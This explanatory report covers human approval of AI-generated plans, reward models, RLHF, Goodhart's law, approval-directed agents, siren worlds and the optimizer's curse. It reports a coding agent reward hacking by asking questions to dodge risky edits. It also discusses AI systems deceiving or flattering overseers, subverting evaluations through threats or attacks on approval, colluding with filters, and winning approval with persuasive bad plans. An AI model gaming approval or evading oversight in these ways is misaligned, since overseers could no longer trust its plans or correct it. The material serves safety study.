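# Using human approval to choose among AI-generated plans, and where it fails

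## How human approval is used to choose among AI plans

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can edit files, run commands or send messages. Because its mistakes have consequences, many people have the agent propose a *plan*, which may cover anything from a single command to a month of work, and then decide whether to let it proceed. The *approver* is the person who accepts, rejects, ranks or rates the plan, and an *approval gate* is a point where the agent cannot continue until the approver says yes. Companies also use human approval to train AI systems, by collecting people's judgements of what a system produces and adjusting it to produce more of what people liked.

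Coding agents show both uses. Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a small online shop's order records from an old database to a new one. The agent could propose an overnight copy, in which the shop closes at midnight, copies everything, and reopens at six. It could propose double writing, in which the shop stays open and saves every new order to both databases for two weeks before switching over. Or it could propose moving the records table by table over a month.

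The developer wants a migration that loses no orders and that the shop can undo if something breaks. How well a plan meets that standard is its *true value*. Nobody can read true value off the page in advance, so the developer's impression of the plan has to serve as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Approval can enter the migration through four arrangements, which real products often combine:

1. The agent proposes one plan, and the developer accepts or rejects it.
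2. The agent proposes all three plans, and the developer picks one.
3. A model that predicts what developers approve picks the plan on the developer's behalf.
4. The company behind the agent has trained it on earlier approvals, which have therefore shaped the plans before this developer sees any of them.

Each arrangement exerts *selection pressure*, meaning it favours plans or systems that do well on the proxy. This is obvious when someone chooses among several options, but less obvious when they only approve or reject one.

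### What a veto selects for

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a typical approval step. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and leave later checks to software, approve it and review each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar step for its own agent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plans have seven parts: goal, context, files to modify, files to create, steps, criteria for checking the result, and risks.

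Letting the agent submit a new plan after each veto can increase the number of flawed plans that go ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the agent's draft migrations are sound and half contain a serious flaw, and that the developer approves 90% of the sound drafts and 30% of the flawed ones. If each request ended with the first approval or rejection, then out of 100 requests, 45 would lead to a sound plan going ahead, 15 to a flawed one, and 40 to no plan at all. If the agent instead redrafts until the developer approves a plan, all 100 requests lead to a plan going ahead, and 25 of those plans are flawed. The developer judges each draft as accurately as before, but reviews more flawed drafts and so approves more of them.

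That sum treats the drafts as independent, but real revisions respond to objections. A developer who complains about the six-hour closure will get drafts with a shorter closure. Often this improves the plan, which is why the option exists. But a flaw the developer never mentions can survive every round, while the faults around it disappear and the plan looks increasingly finished. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a review tool for this process, in which the developer comments on particular parts of a structured plan and the agent revises it before any coding begins. Review and revision took longer with the tool, which could mean closer scrutiny or merely more work.

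### Picking a winner, or letting software pick

Several products let the user request more than one candidate. OpenAI's *Command line options*, the reference page for its coding agent Codex, lists a setting for one to four attempts at a task. Cursor, a code editor, allows up to eight agents on one request, each in its own copy of the code, according to its release note *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. The candidates in these products are usually finished code rather than written plans, but the user chooses among them in the same way. Some developers generate and compare several plans themselves before any code is written. *The Work Behind Delegation*, a 2026 study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes one who asked two models for plans from similar prompts, had each add the other's good ideas to its own plan, and then had one model merge the results and the other check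 them.

When a person chooses among several plans, the winner has to look better than all the others, not just good enough to approve. Whether it does depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck in how it reads. A tired developer may like the overnight copy, for example, because it fits in five lines and has a definite finishing time. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks much better than it is.

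Comparing eight candidates is also a lot of work, and companies have begun to automate it. Cursor later added a judge that waits for all the parallel agents to finish, then recommends one solution and explains the choice in a comment. Anthropic has similarly automated the veto. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in this mode unless the user or the organisation has set another. The developer might approve the double-writing plan in the evening and let software allow or block each step overnight. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

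This kind of judge can be a general-purpose language model given instructions, though strictly speaking, an *approval model* is one trained on records of what people preferred.

### Building an approval model from comparisons

Most of the technical literature calls an approval model a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the usual method. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or score an answer's quality, so a company shows raters two answers to the same request and records which they prefer. Here the answers would be two migration plans.

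The next step supposes that each plan has a hidden score, $r$, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often raters choose one plan over the other. The standard formula, from Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952, is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If double writing scores 2 and the overnight copy scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will prefer double writing. A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100.

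To fit the scores, engineers run this calculation backwards, starting from the recorded choices and looking for the scores that would make them most probable. If 73 of 100 raters chose double writing, the best-fitting gap in scores is very close to 1. To score plans that no rater has seen, engineers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with an output that produces a single number, and train the whole model on many thousands of comparisons until its numbers predict the raters' choices.

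The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every plan's score changes no prediction. An approval model can therefore rank three disastrous migrations with complete confidence, and its comparisons don't establish what score makes a plan acceptable.

The basic formula also treats all raters as alike, but Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement multiplies the gap by a reliability score for each rater. With a reliability of 0.2, a rater facing the same gap of 1 would choose double writing only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Random carelessness mostly makes the scores less precise. A shared preference does more harm because averaging across raters doesn't remove it. If most raters like short plans, the approval model will learn that short plans are good.

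### Best-of-n selection and RLHF

The simplest use of an approval model is *best-of-n selection*. The agent generates *n* candidate plans, the approval model scores each one, and the software keeps the plan with the highest score. With *n* equal to 3, this is the shop example again, except that a model chooses instead of the developer. The method needs no further training of the agent and works with almost any system. A larger *n* makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent plan but also, as Liu and colleagues note, a plan that exploits an error in the approval model.

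*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, changes the agent itself. In the usual sequence, engineers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people, then build an approval model from comparisons. In the last stage the system produces answers, the approval model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The adjustment usually aims at the following quantity:

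$$\text{average approval score} \;-\; \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new system}\,\|\,\text{starting system})$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting system, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty limits this movement because the approval model learned from the kinds of answers the raters saw. As training pushes the system towards new kinds of answers, the approval model has to score them even though nobody has checked its accuracy on them. Some newer methods train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate approval model; the best known of them still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

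Best-of-n selection leaves the agent as it was, and the developer can still go and look at the losing plans. After RLHF there may be no losers to look at. If raters found table-by-table migrations tedious, the agent may hardly ever propose one, and the developer who picks freely among three plans is picking from what earlier raters let through. (A more thoroughgoing proposal, the *approval-directed agent*, would have no goal of its own and simply take whatever action its overseer would rate highest.)

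The raters can also be the users. Cursor's editor suggests a programmer's next change, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions. In their simplified illustration, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion scores $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Whether the code is correct affects the score only through what the user notices before accepting or rejecting it. Because rejections also train the model, a user who rejects a suggestion helps decide what other users will see later.

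Cursor has extended the approach to its full coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports new versions as often as every five hours. It also describes a case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal through behaviour the designers did not want. Part of the score depended on the agent's edits, and code it had not written could not count against it, so the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking a clarifying question is often wise before a database migration, and no single question would have looked wrong to a user. The engineers found the problem through monitoring and changed the scoring before the agent's rate of editing collapsed.

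### Goodhart's law

This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) recalls Goodhart's own version, from a 1975 article on monetary policy, which was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the law to cases in which people optimise a useful metric so far that further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. When the metric is a proxy for true value, this is usually called *overoptimisation*. They add that how much the law matters depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

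According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a stream of short, simple suggestions. It then also measured how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning tended to write long completions padded with comments, so the company added a penalty for those.

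Approval is evidence that a plan is good to the extent that the reviewer would have rejected a bad one. The shop's developer approved 90% of sound drafts and 30% of flawed ones, so a sound draft was three times as likely to be approved. Now suppose that training on approvals teaches the agent a good deal about presentation but nothing about databases, until the developer approves 80% of flawed drafts. Half the drafts are still flawed. The share of drafts that the developer approves rises from 60% to 85%, which looks like progress, but the share of approved drafts that contain a serious flaw rises from 25% to 47%.

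Training on approvals can also teach an agent to plan better migrations, in which case a rising approval rate reflects better plans. But the rate would also rise if the plans only looked better to the approver. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of the plans' true value that doesn't depend on the approver's first impression, such as whether the migration lost any orders.

### Three ways approval can fail

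If the developer approves the overnight copy and it turns out badly, the approval may have failed because the developer lacked information. For example, a billing program might write to the old database at three every morning, and the plan might not mention it. A careful expert reading the same plan would also have approved it. This is hard to avoid when the agent writes the plan, because the risks section contains only the risks the agent included.

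The approver may instead have had all the facts but lacked the **attention or skill** to use them. The plan may have listed the billing program on its fourth page, but the developer skimmed it or did not see why it mattered. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision can give an automated process a mere "veneer of human oversight". They say real oversight requires understanding the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to change. Fuller disclosure can supply missing information but make this failure worse, because a forty-page plan is harder to read well than a four-page one.

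In the remaining case, the developer knows everything relevant, understands it, and approves something they will later **regret**. They see that the overnight copy cannot be undone, accept the risk because the shop's owner wants the job done by Friday, and wish on Monday that they had not. A day's delay or a second approver without the deadline might have helped, but a longer plan or a more expert reader would not have. Regret is the hardest of these failures to measure. The number of characters that Copilot's users accept and then delete is a fairly close measure, but it does not separate code deleted out of regret from code deleted because of a bug that nobody could have seen at the time.

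## Arguments for and against relying on approval

People debated approval as a safeguard years before coding agents had a plan mode. Most of them were thinking about AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, so they relied on reasoning and thought experiments, with almost no data.

### Tool AI

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue some goal with overwhelming force, so it wanted to work out how to give such a machine a harmless goal. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*.

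Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded when the driver follows its route, so nothing in its design favours tricking the driver. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. He thought programmers could usually choose which of the two to build, because most software calculates first and acts afterwards.

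Karnofsky also answered some objections. One was that an AI able to rewrite itself must become an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Another was that a planner has to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool could take its data as fixed and recommend further collection to a person, who might stop reviewing some requests once they had proved harmless. A third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that security measures were needed to stop them. He may be right, but the safety of tools would then depend on everyone being willing to keep using them.

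*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of relying on human approval with a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system proposes two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person can easily choose between them, but only because the outcome of each plan is plainly stated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, concentrated on that last step in his reply. He said Karnofsky's design contained four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to find good plans without checking every possible plan, and one to explain the result. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move based on a search of billions of positions, and the full explanation would be the search itself. A planner might produce a DNA sequence for a protein that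 cures cancer, and no scientist could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as intended.

A designer might then require plans to be understandable, but the program would have to choose explanations by their effect on the user, and someone has to specify which effect counts. Suppose the program scores explanations by how accurate the user's beliefs become. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which makes the reply true and ends the disease at no cost. If the program instead scores explanations by how good the final outcome is, a false explanation that leads the user to a good outcome will score well.

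A tool, as Karnofsky defined it, has no score for the user's reaction. Google Maps avoids Yudkowsky's problem because its designers chose the display format in advance, and a line on a map shows a driver most of what matters about a route. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many kinds of plan a display like that could convey. In a later exchange, Karnofsky said that ordinary software developers regularly build interfaces that make complicated programs understandable. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and made it hardly possible to explain any one recommendation.

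Yudkowsky also doubted that tools were the natural form of software. Human advice often isn't worth the time and effort it takes, so a car applies stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. For the same reason, Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's review of each action with review by a second model.

Karnofsky later moved some way towards his critics. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls thinking that the tool–agent distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks, a view he gave up as he got to know the field. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his technical reasons, which were that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods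 made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

### Whether planning can be separated from acting

Two commenters on an online forum discussed whether a designer can make an AI safe by having it write plans for people to carry out. The critic said that giving someone a plan is already an action, since the reader will respond to it. On this view, the designer has just made people part of the system that carries out the plan, and a hostile superintelligence that could only write plans would still win.

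The defender replied that this assumes the program considers the effects of showing its plan. Suppose someone asks a planning program, for fun, how to make as many paperclips as possible. The program looks for a plan that would produce many paperclips if somebody carried it out, not a text that would lead to many paperclips if somebody read it. The two searches can produce very different results.

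The critic accepted the distinction for a newly built planner but expected it to fade. A user who notices manipulative plans will correct the planner to stop producing them, and from then on people's reactions help determine what it produces. The defender agreed that a planner that collects data on its user's preferences might get them wrong.

The argument for separation is therefore strongest when the planner doesn't learn from anyone's verdicts. If the developer of the online shop rejects a migration plan and the agent learns nothing from it, the agent is under no pressure to write persuasively. Cursor trains its coding agent on users' reactions, which improves the agent faster but removes this protection.

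### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a system that acts on its own but takes its standard of judgement from a person. He calls the AI Arthur and the person Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. It considers the actions available.
2. For each action, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
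3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh sometimes actually rates an action, and Arthur uses the rating to improve its estimates. Hugh does not need to be involved otherwise, so this requires much less human involvement than an approval gate.

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. Hugh might therefore wonder why he shouldn't do the work himself. Christiano's *Approval directed agents* answers that Arthur may make billions of small decisions a second, each as well considered as if Hugh had thought about it in depth. The Hugh that Arthur imagines can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can also help the real Hugh become a better overseer, or even oversee its own more powerful successor.

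The design also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. The ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. If Hugh instead rated a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge holds (numbers invented for this report), Arthur would take the detour, because driving across would still have an expected rating of only 0.99.

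Christiano claims that relying on approval has several advantages over giving an AI a goal. One is that Hugh has less to judge. He might have to become far wiser than anyone alive to rate a whole future, but he needs to know only what Arthur knows to rate an action. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence.

He also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, and somebody will probably notice and fix the problem. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Arthur has no goal of its own. It shuts down if Hugh would rate that more highly, even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on.

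These advantages depend on Arthur considering only the rating of the action in front of it. If Arthur tried to collect as much approval as possible over the coming year, it might do well by flattering or deceiving Hugh. Under Christiano's rule, a plan to deceive Hugh gets the rating Hugh would give that plan if he understood it, which is presumably low. (MONA, a later training method, relies on a similar restriction.)

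Hugh can still misunderstand an action and rate it too highly, and Christiano accepts that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find such actions. He suggests making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed as well. Arthur would then not search for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of the search. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether this really differs from maximising a score. One sceptic says that until somebody writes down the mathematics of what the agent does instead, it may turn out to be maximising a score after all.

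Another sceptic imagined the crudest version of Arthur, which shows a simulated Hugh a description of every possible sequence of actions and takes the one he rates highest. One of those descriptions will brainwash him. A defender replied that the danger comes from searching over whole sequences, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process suggests the actions. But the defender conceded that even a stupid process will suggest actions that Hugh misjudges if it runs for long enough.

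Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that engineers could build with existing techniques, though he expected it to perform poorly at first. One learning system proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the action simply goes ahead. The rest of the time, a second system decides whether to challenge it. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AI assistants of the same type. The first system can't predict which proposals will be reviewed, so it has to treat every one as if it might be.

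For this to work, the AI must be able to explain its actions nearly as well as it chooses them, and the assistants must enable the person to judge the explanations. The AI must also have no way to win approval by subverting the evaluation. Christiano thinks that a rival system could expose an ordinary lie, but that threats are harder to deal with, as are attacks on the user's computer that register approval before anyone has consulted the rival. He had earlier suggested passing the systems' messages through a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea when he realised that the stronger systems might communicate with the filter. He called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

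### How robust is predicted approval?

Christiano argues that an AI can start with any of a wide range of good-enough interpretations of human preferences and gradually move towards the correct one, because it will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them. It needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of being killed.

Yudkowsky objected to this optimism, in remarks that Christiano recorded. While learning to predict Hugh, the AI might adopt a general rule, such as that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, along with a slightly wrong idea of what Hugh finds useful. Together, these could fit every ordinary case but, in an unusual one, lead the AI to recommend something that kills him. Christiano was unconvinced. He said this would be an obviously bad prediction, and the question was how hard it would be for an AI to notice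 that. But he acknowledged that it might seem obvious to us partly because we are humans predicting humans.

Ryan Carey, another participant, suggested that both views could be right under different conditions. If the AI chooses from roughly the range of things people do, an action close to a good one is probably also good. If it searches for the highest-rated action of any kind, it may choose one far outside that range, where a small error in its predictions can determine which action it picks. The penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting system guards against the same danger.

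Christiano's broader defence compares approval-direction with goal-directed AI. Critics say that nobody can define what Hugh would approve of on reflection, or build a machine that reliably maximises it. Christiano replies that a goal-directed AI likewise needs a definition of a good outcome and a reliable maximiser. Critics answer that approval-direction then only moves the hard problems into the definition of approval or the workings of the agent. If both sides are right, there is reason to prefer his design to a goal-directed one, but not yet reason to trust it with anything important.

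Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to keep the idea but drop the training scheme Christiano attached to it. In that scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person working with AI assistants helps to train a slightly better AI, and the process repeats. Byrnes doubts that this would produce very powerful AI. He builds instead on a comparison by researcher Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the output of its own scoring program may edit the program, but if it uses the current program to judge that plan, the plan scores badly. Likewise, an AI that maximises a person's evaluation may brainwash the person, but not if the person judges that plan beforehand.

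An AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned imitation of the person has to judge them. The imitation may diverge from the real person, and it won't be able to judge plans that involve scientific ideas the person has never met. Byrnes doesn't claim to solve either problem, but he thinks human pride shows that the basic arrangement can exist. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise but dislikes the idea of winning it by a trick, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the trick before Alex tries it.

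One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Another suspected that Alex's restraint has to do with what would happen if Hugh found out. Byrnes maintains that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident nobody will ever know, and that even a few such cases prove a brain can work this way. He says he has no plan for building an AI that works this way. Alex might still trick Hugh if he had strong enough reasons, so the analogy shows that this kind of motive is possible but not that it is dependable.

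### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examined what happens when a search for attractive plans goes very far. He begins with a malicious superintelligence restricted to proposing future worlds and giving honest instructions for bringing them about. People inspect each world before deciding whether to accept it. The AI would design a *siren world*, his term for a world that seems irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible things.

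The inspectors' values, hunches and every test they can think of are together much simpler than an entire future universe, so that universe could contain many horrors that none of the tests would detect. Armstrong imagines a world that resolves each of his doubts as it arises, so he becomes more convinced the longer he looks.

Armstrong then removes the malicious AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will come across them even if nobody designed them. He admits that good worlds might well outnumber them, because a siren world needs both the horrors and the means of hiding them. But he thinks *marketing worlds* are a further danger. These contain no deliberate evil, but they rank highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, and they may be terrible in every other way.

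Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score on a test they both know. One looks after happy people and leaves them largely free, and the other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. The second would win because its puppets can always give the inspector what the test rewards, while really happy people have other things to do. Adding an automated check before the human inspection doesn't solve the problem, because the search will then favour worlds that both pass the check and win over the inspector.

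Armstrong's remedy is to search less. People could accept a randomly chosen world from those that seem good enough or, as a commenter suggested, stop at the first acceptable one. They could also limit the number of candidates. A thousand random worlds would probably include no siren or marketing worlds, but no good ones either, and he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion. He therefore prefers to build the candidates from realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give $2^{25}$ (about 33.6 million) possible futures, and if the decisions are important, some of those futures should be acceptable. This works only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

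Commenters objected that lowering the threshold need not improve whatever the criteria left out. It helps when plans score highly because they sacrifice something unmeasured, but it is unlikely to help when few of the plans have the missing quality at all. Suppose the online shop's developer compares migration plans on speed and cost but forgets to ask whether the shop can undo them. If the fastest plans are fast because they skip the backup, choosing an acceptable plan instead makes a backup more likely. But if hardly any of the agent's plans include a backup, the developer will probably end up without one either way.

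### Honest plans that are still bad

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that approval won't be enough even if the AI is honest, though many people hope it will be. He imagines people who give an AI detailed feedback, hear the truth about what its plans would do, and have the final say. They can still approve bad plans, because true statements in the right order can persuade people of too much. This can happen without the AI having any manipulative thoughts, because developers who keep the systems whose plans people find convincing may get systems that are good at convincing people.

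Steiner distinguishes two kinds of error. One is the object-level error, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. He got what he asked for but had not thought about food. People make such mistakes when they forget to ask about an effect they would care about, feel they must judge a plan by respectable measures, or are too attached to the plan to take its problems seriously.

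A meta-level error can occur when a plan leaves some decisions for later and the procedure for making them is bad. For example, a plan might tell the AI to learn more about the world and then use a flawed procedure to decide what to do. Steiner compares an AI that modifies itself to water running downhill. Many rivers reach the Atlantic, so it is hard to tell where water that ends up there started. An AI's values could similarly settle into a state that depends very little on the people who approved the plan, and a search for appealing plans could find one that leads to that state.

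One commenter thought the people in this story would be more careful. Given an honest superintelligence, they would first ask it which questions they would regret asking and what precautions to take. Another replied that no AI can avoid ever misleading anyone, because any statement will make some of a listener's beliefs more accurate and others less so. The most an AI can do is avoid misleading people about things that matter to them, which requires knowing what those things are. For example, a five-line summary of the overnight copy leaves out nearly everything about the database. Whether omitting the billing program that runs at three in the morning misleads the developer depends on what the developer cares about.

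This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on honesty alone, though an imperfectly honest AI could still warn people about many things they would regret. Steiner himself calls the plan he criticises a strawman, since nobody in AI safety intends to solve deception and then simply optimise for approval. He objects to a tendency to trust human oversight too much, for instance in proposals to build a plausibly dangerous AI and audit it before release.

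### What standard is there beyond approval?

Steiner considers the objection that it may seem odd to call a plan bad if people understand it and honestly approve of it. He denies that he is appealing to some hidden essence of rightness. He thinks of human values as a set of ideas that help describe how people act, decide, bargain and reflect on themselves. What people approve of today is one source of evidence about those values. Others include what their behaviour implies they want, what they actually enjoy, what their communities value, and what they will approve of later. Selecting plans for today's approval can make that approval diverge from all the other evidence.

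In many cases, judging whether an approved plan was bad doesn't require a theory of value. The shop's developer wanted a migration that lost no orders, so an approved plan that loses some is bad by the developer's own standard. Christiano's design also goes beyond actual approval, because Arthur has to predict what Hugh would say after several hours of thought, even if Hugh might say something different in a hurry.

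Approval is harder to rely on when people later regret it. A developer might accept an irreversible migration on Friday and wish on Monday that they had refused. Both answers are sincere, and the developer may have had the same facts in mind each time. Anyone who sides with Monday's answer has to argue that something was wrong with Friday's, such as deadline pressure. Another person might think Friday's choice was reasonable and Monday's regret was just disappointment.

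The objection is strongest against Steiner's meta-level errors. A plan that changes how people judge things can also change how they judge the plan, so they may approve of it both before and after. Anyone who still calls it bad has to show that other evidence about their values outweighs two sincere approvals, and Steiner gives no method for weighing them. Christiano has a related worry that Hugh's priorities might change if he thought for a very long time, so Christiano prefers to imagine him spending a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. That should be too short to change Hugh's values, but it may also be too short for him to notice some mistakes.

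## The mathematics of picking the best-rated plan

Armstrong advised searching less. How much less depends on the kind of mistakes the approver makes, and in simple cases it can be calculated with arithmetic.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the developer of the online shop gives every migration plan a score, and that

$$\text{approval} = \text{true value} + \text{error}.$$

Suppose also that true value and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's plans are then worth 0 on average, and the developer is as likely to overrate any given plan as to underrate it.

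The agent writes $n$ plans and the developer takes the one with the highest score. Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Approval is the sum of two independent parts, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The two parts vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score:

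$$\text{winner's approval} = \sqrt2\,m_n, \qquad \text{winner's true value} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt2}.$$

With 16 plans, the winner has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. The developer doesn't systematically overrate or underrate any plan, but a plan is more likely to win if the error in its score is positive.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some faulty simulation figures in their original paper, but this pattern held.

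Having more plans to choose from still helps the developer. The winner of 100 plans is worth 1.77 on average, against 0.73 for the winner of 4, even though its score overstates its value by more. Overestimates hurt bidders at an auction more directly, because they pay what they bid. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some examples from a review of this *winner's curse*. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids came to 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids to 370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars, the average winning bid was 10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some. An overrated plan does not in itself harm the developer, but relying on the rating does, for instance when the developer skips a backup because the plan looked so safe.

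Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the average, with less reliable scores shrunk more. Here that means halving every score, which gives an unbiased forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinking changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. If a score's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer multiplies the score by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. A plan that scores 3 with $\sigma = 2$ then has an expected value of 0.6, while a plan that scores 2 with $\sigma = 0.5$ has an expected value of 1.6. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options after an experiment, also distinguishes correcting the winner's estimate from avoiding a bad choice, and shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants.

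The winner's curse can cause real losses when someone chooses repeatedly. Suppose every revision of a plan is 0.1 worse than the plan it replaces, and the revisions otherwise differ only in how well they read. A developer who adopts any revision that looks better will adopt some of them, losing 0.1 each time. If this happens in 30% of rounds, the plan gets worse by 0.03 a round on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves a result of this kind for AI systems that revise themselves and test each revision on fresh material. Producing more candidates in each round makes a harmful change more likely. Reusing the same test changes the dynamics, partly because later versions then have to beat the current version's lucky score.

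### A few persuasive bad plans

Now suppose that 1 candidate in 100 is a persuasive bad plan, with an approval of 4 and a true value of −5. The other 99 in 100 behave as before. An ordinary plan scores above 4 with probability $q = 0.0023$, so a persuasive plan usually wins if there is one in the batch. The exact chance is the probability that no ordinary plan scores above 4, minus the probability that this is true and the batch also contains no persuasive plan:

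$$P(\text{persuasive plan wins}) = (1-0.99q)^n - \big(0.99(1-q)\big)^n.$$

With 16 candidates, this is 0.9636 − 0.8201, or about 14.3%. When an ordinary plan wins instead, it is worth 1.25 on average. The expected true value of the winner is therefore 0.143 × (−5) + 0.857 × 1.25, which is about 0.36. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives the last two columns here:

| Candidates | Winner's approval, ordinary plans only | Winner's true value, ordinary plans only | Chance a persuasive plan wins | Winner's true value with persuasive plans |
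|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.9% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 14.3% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 50.3% | −1.58 |

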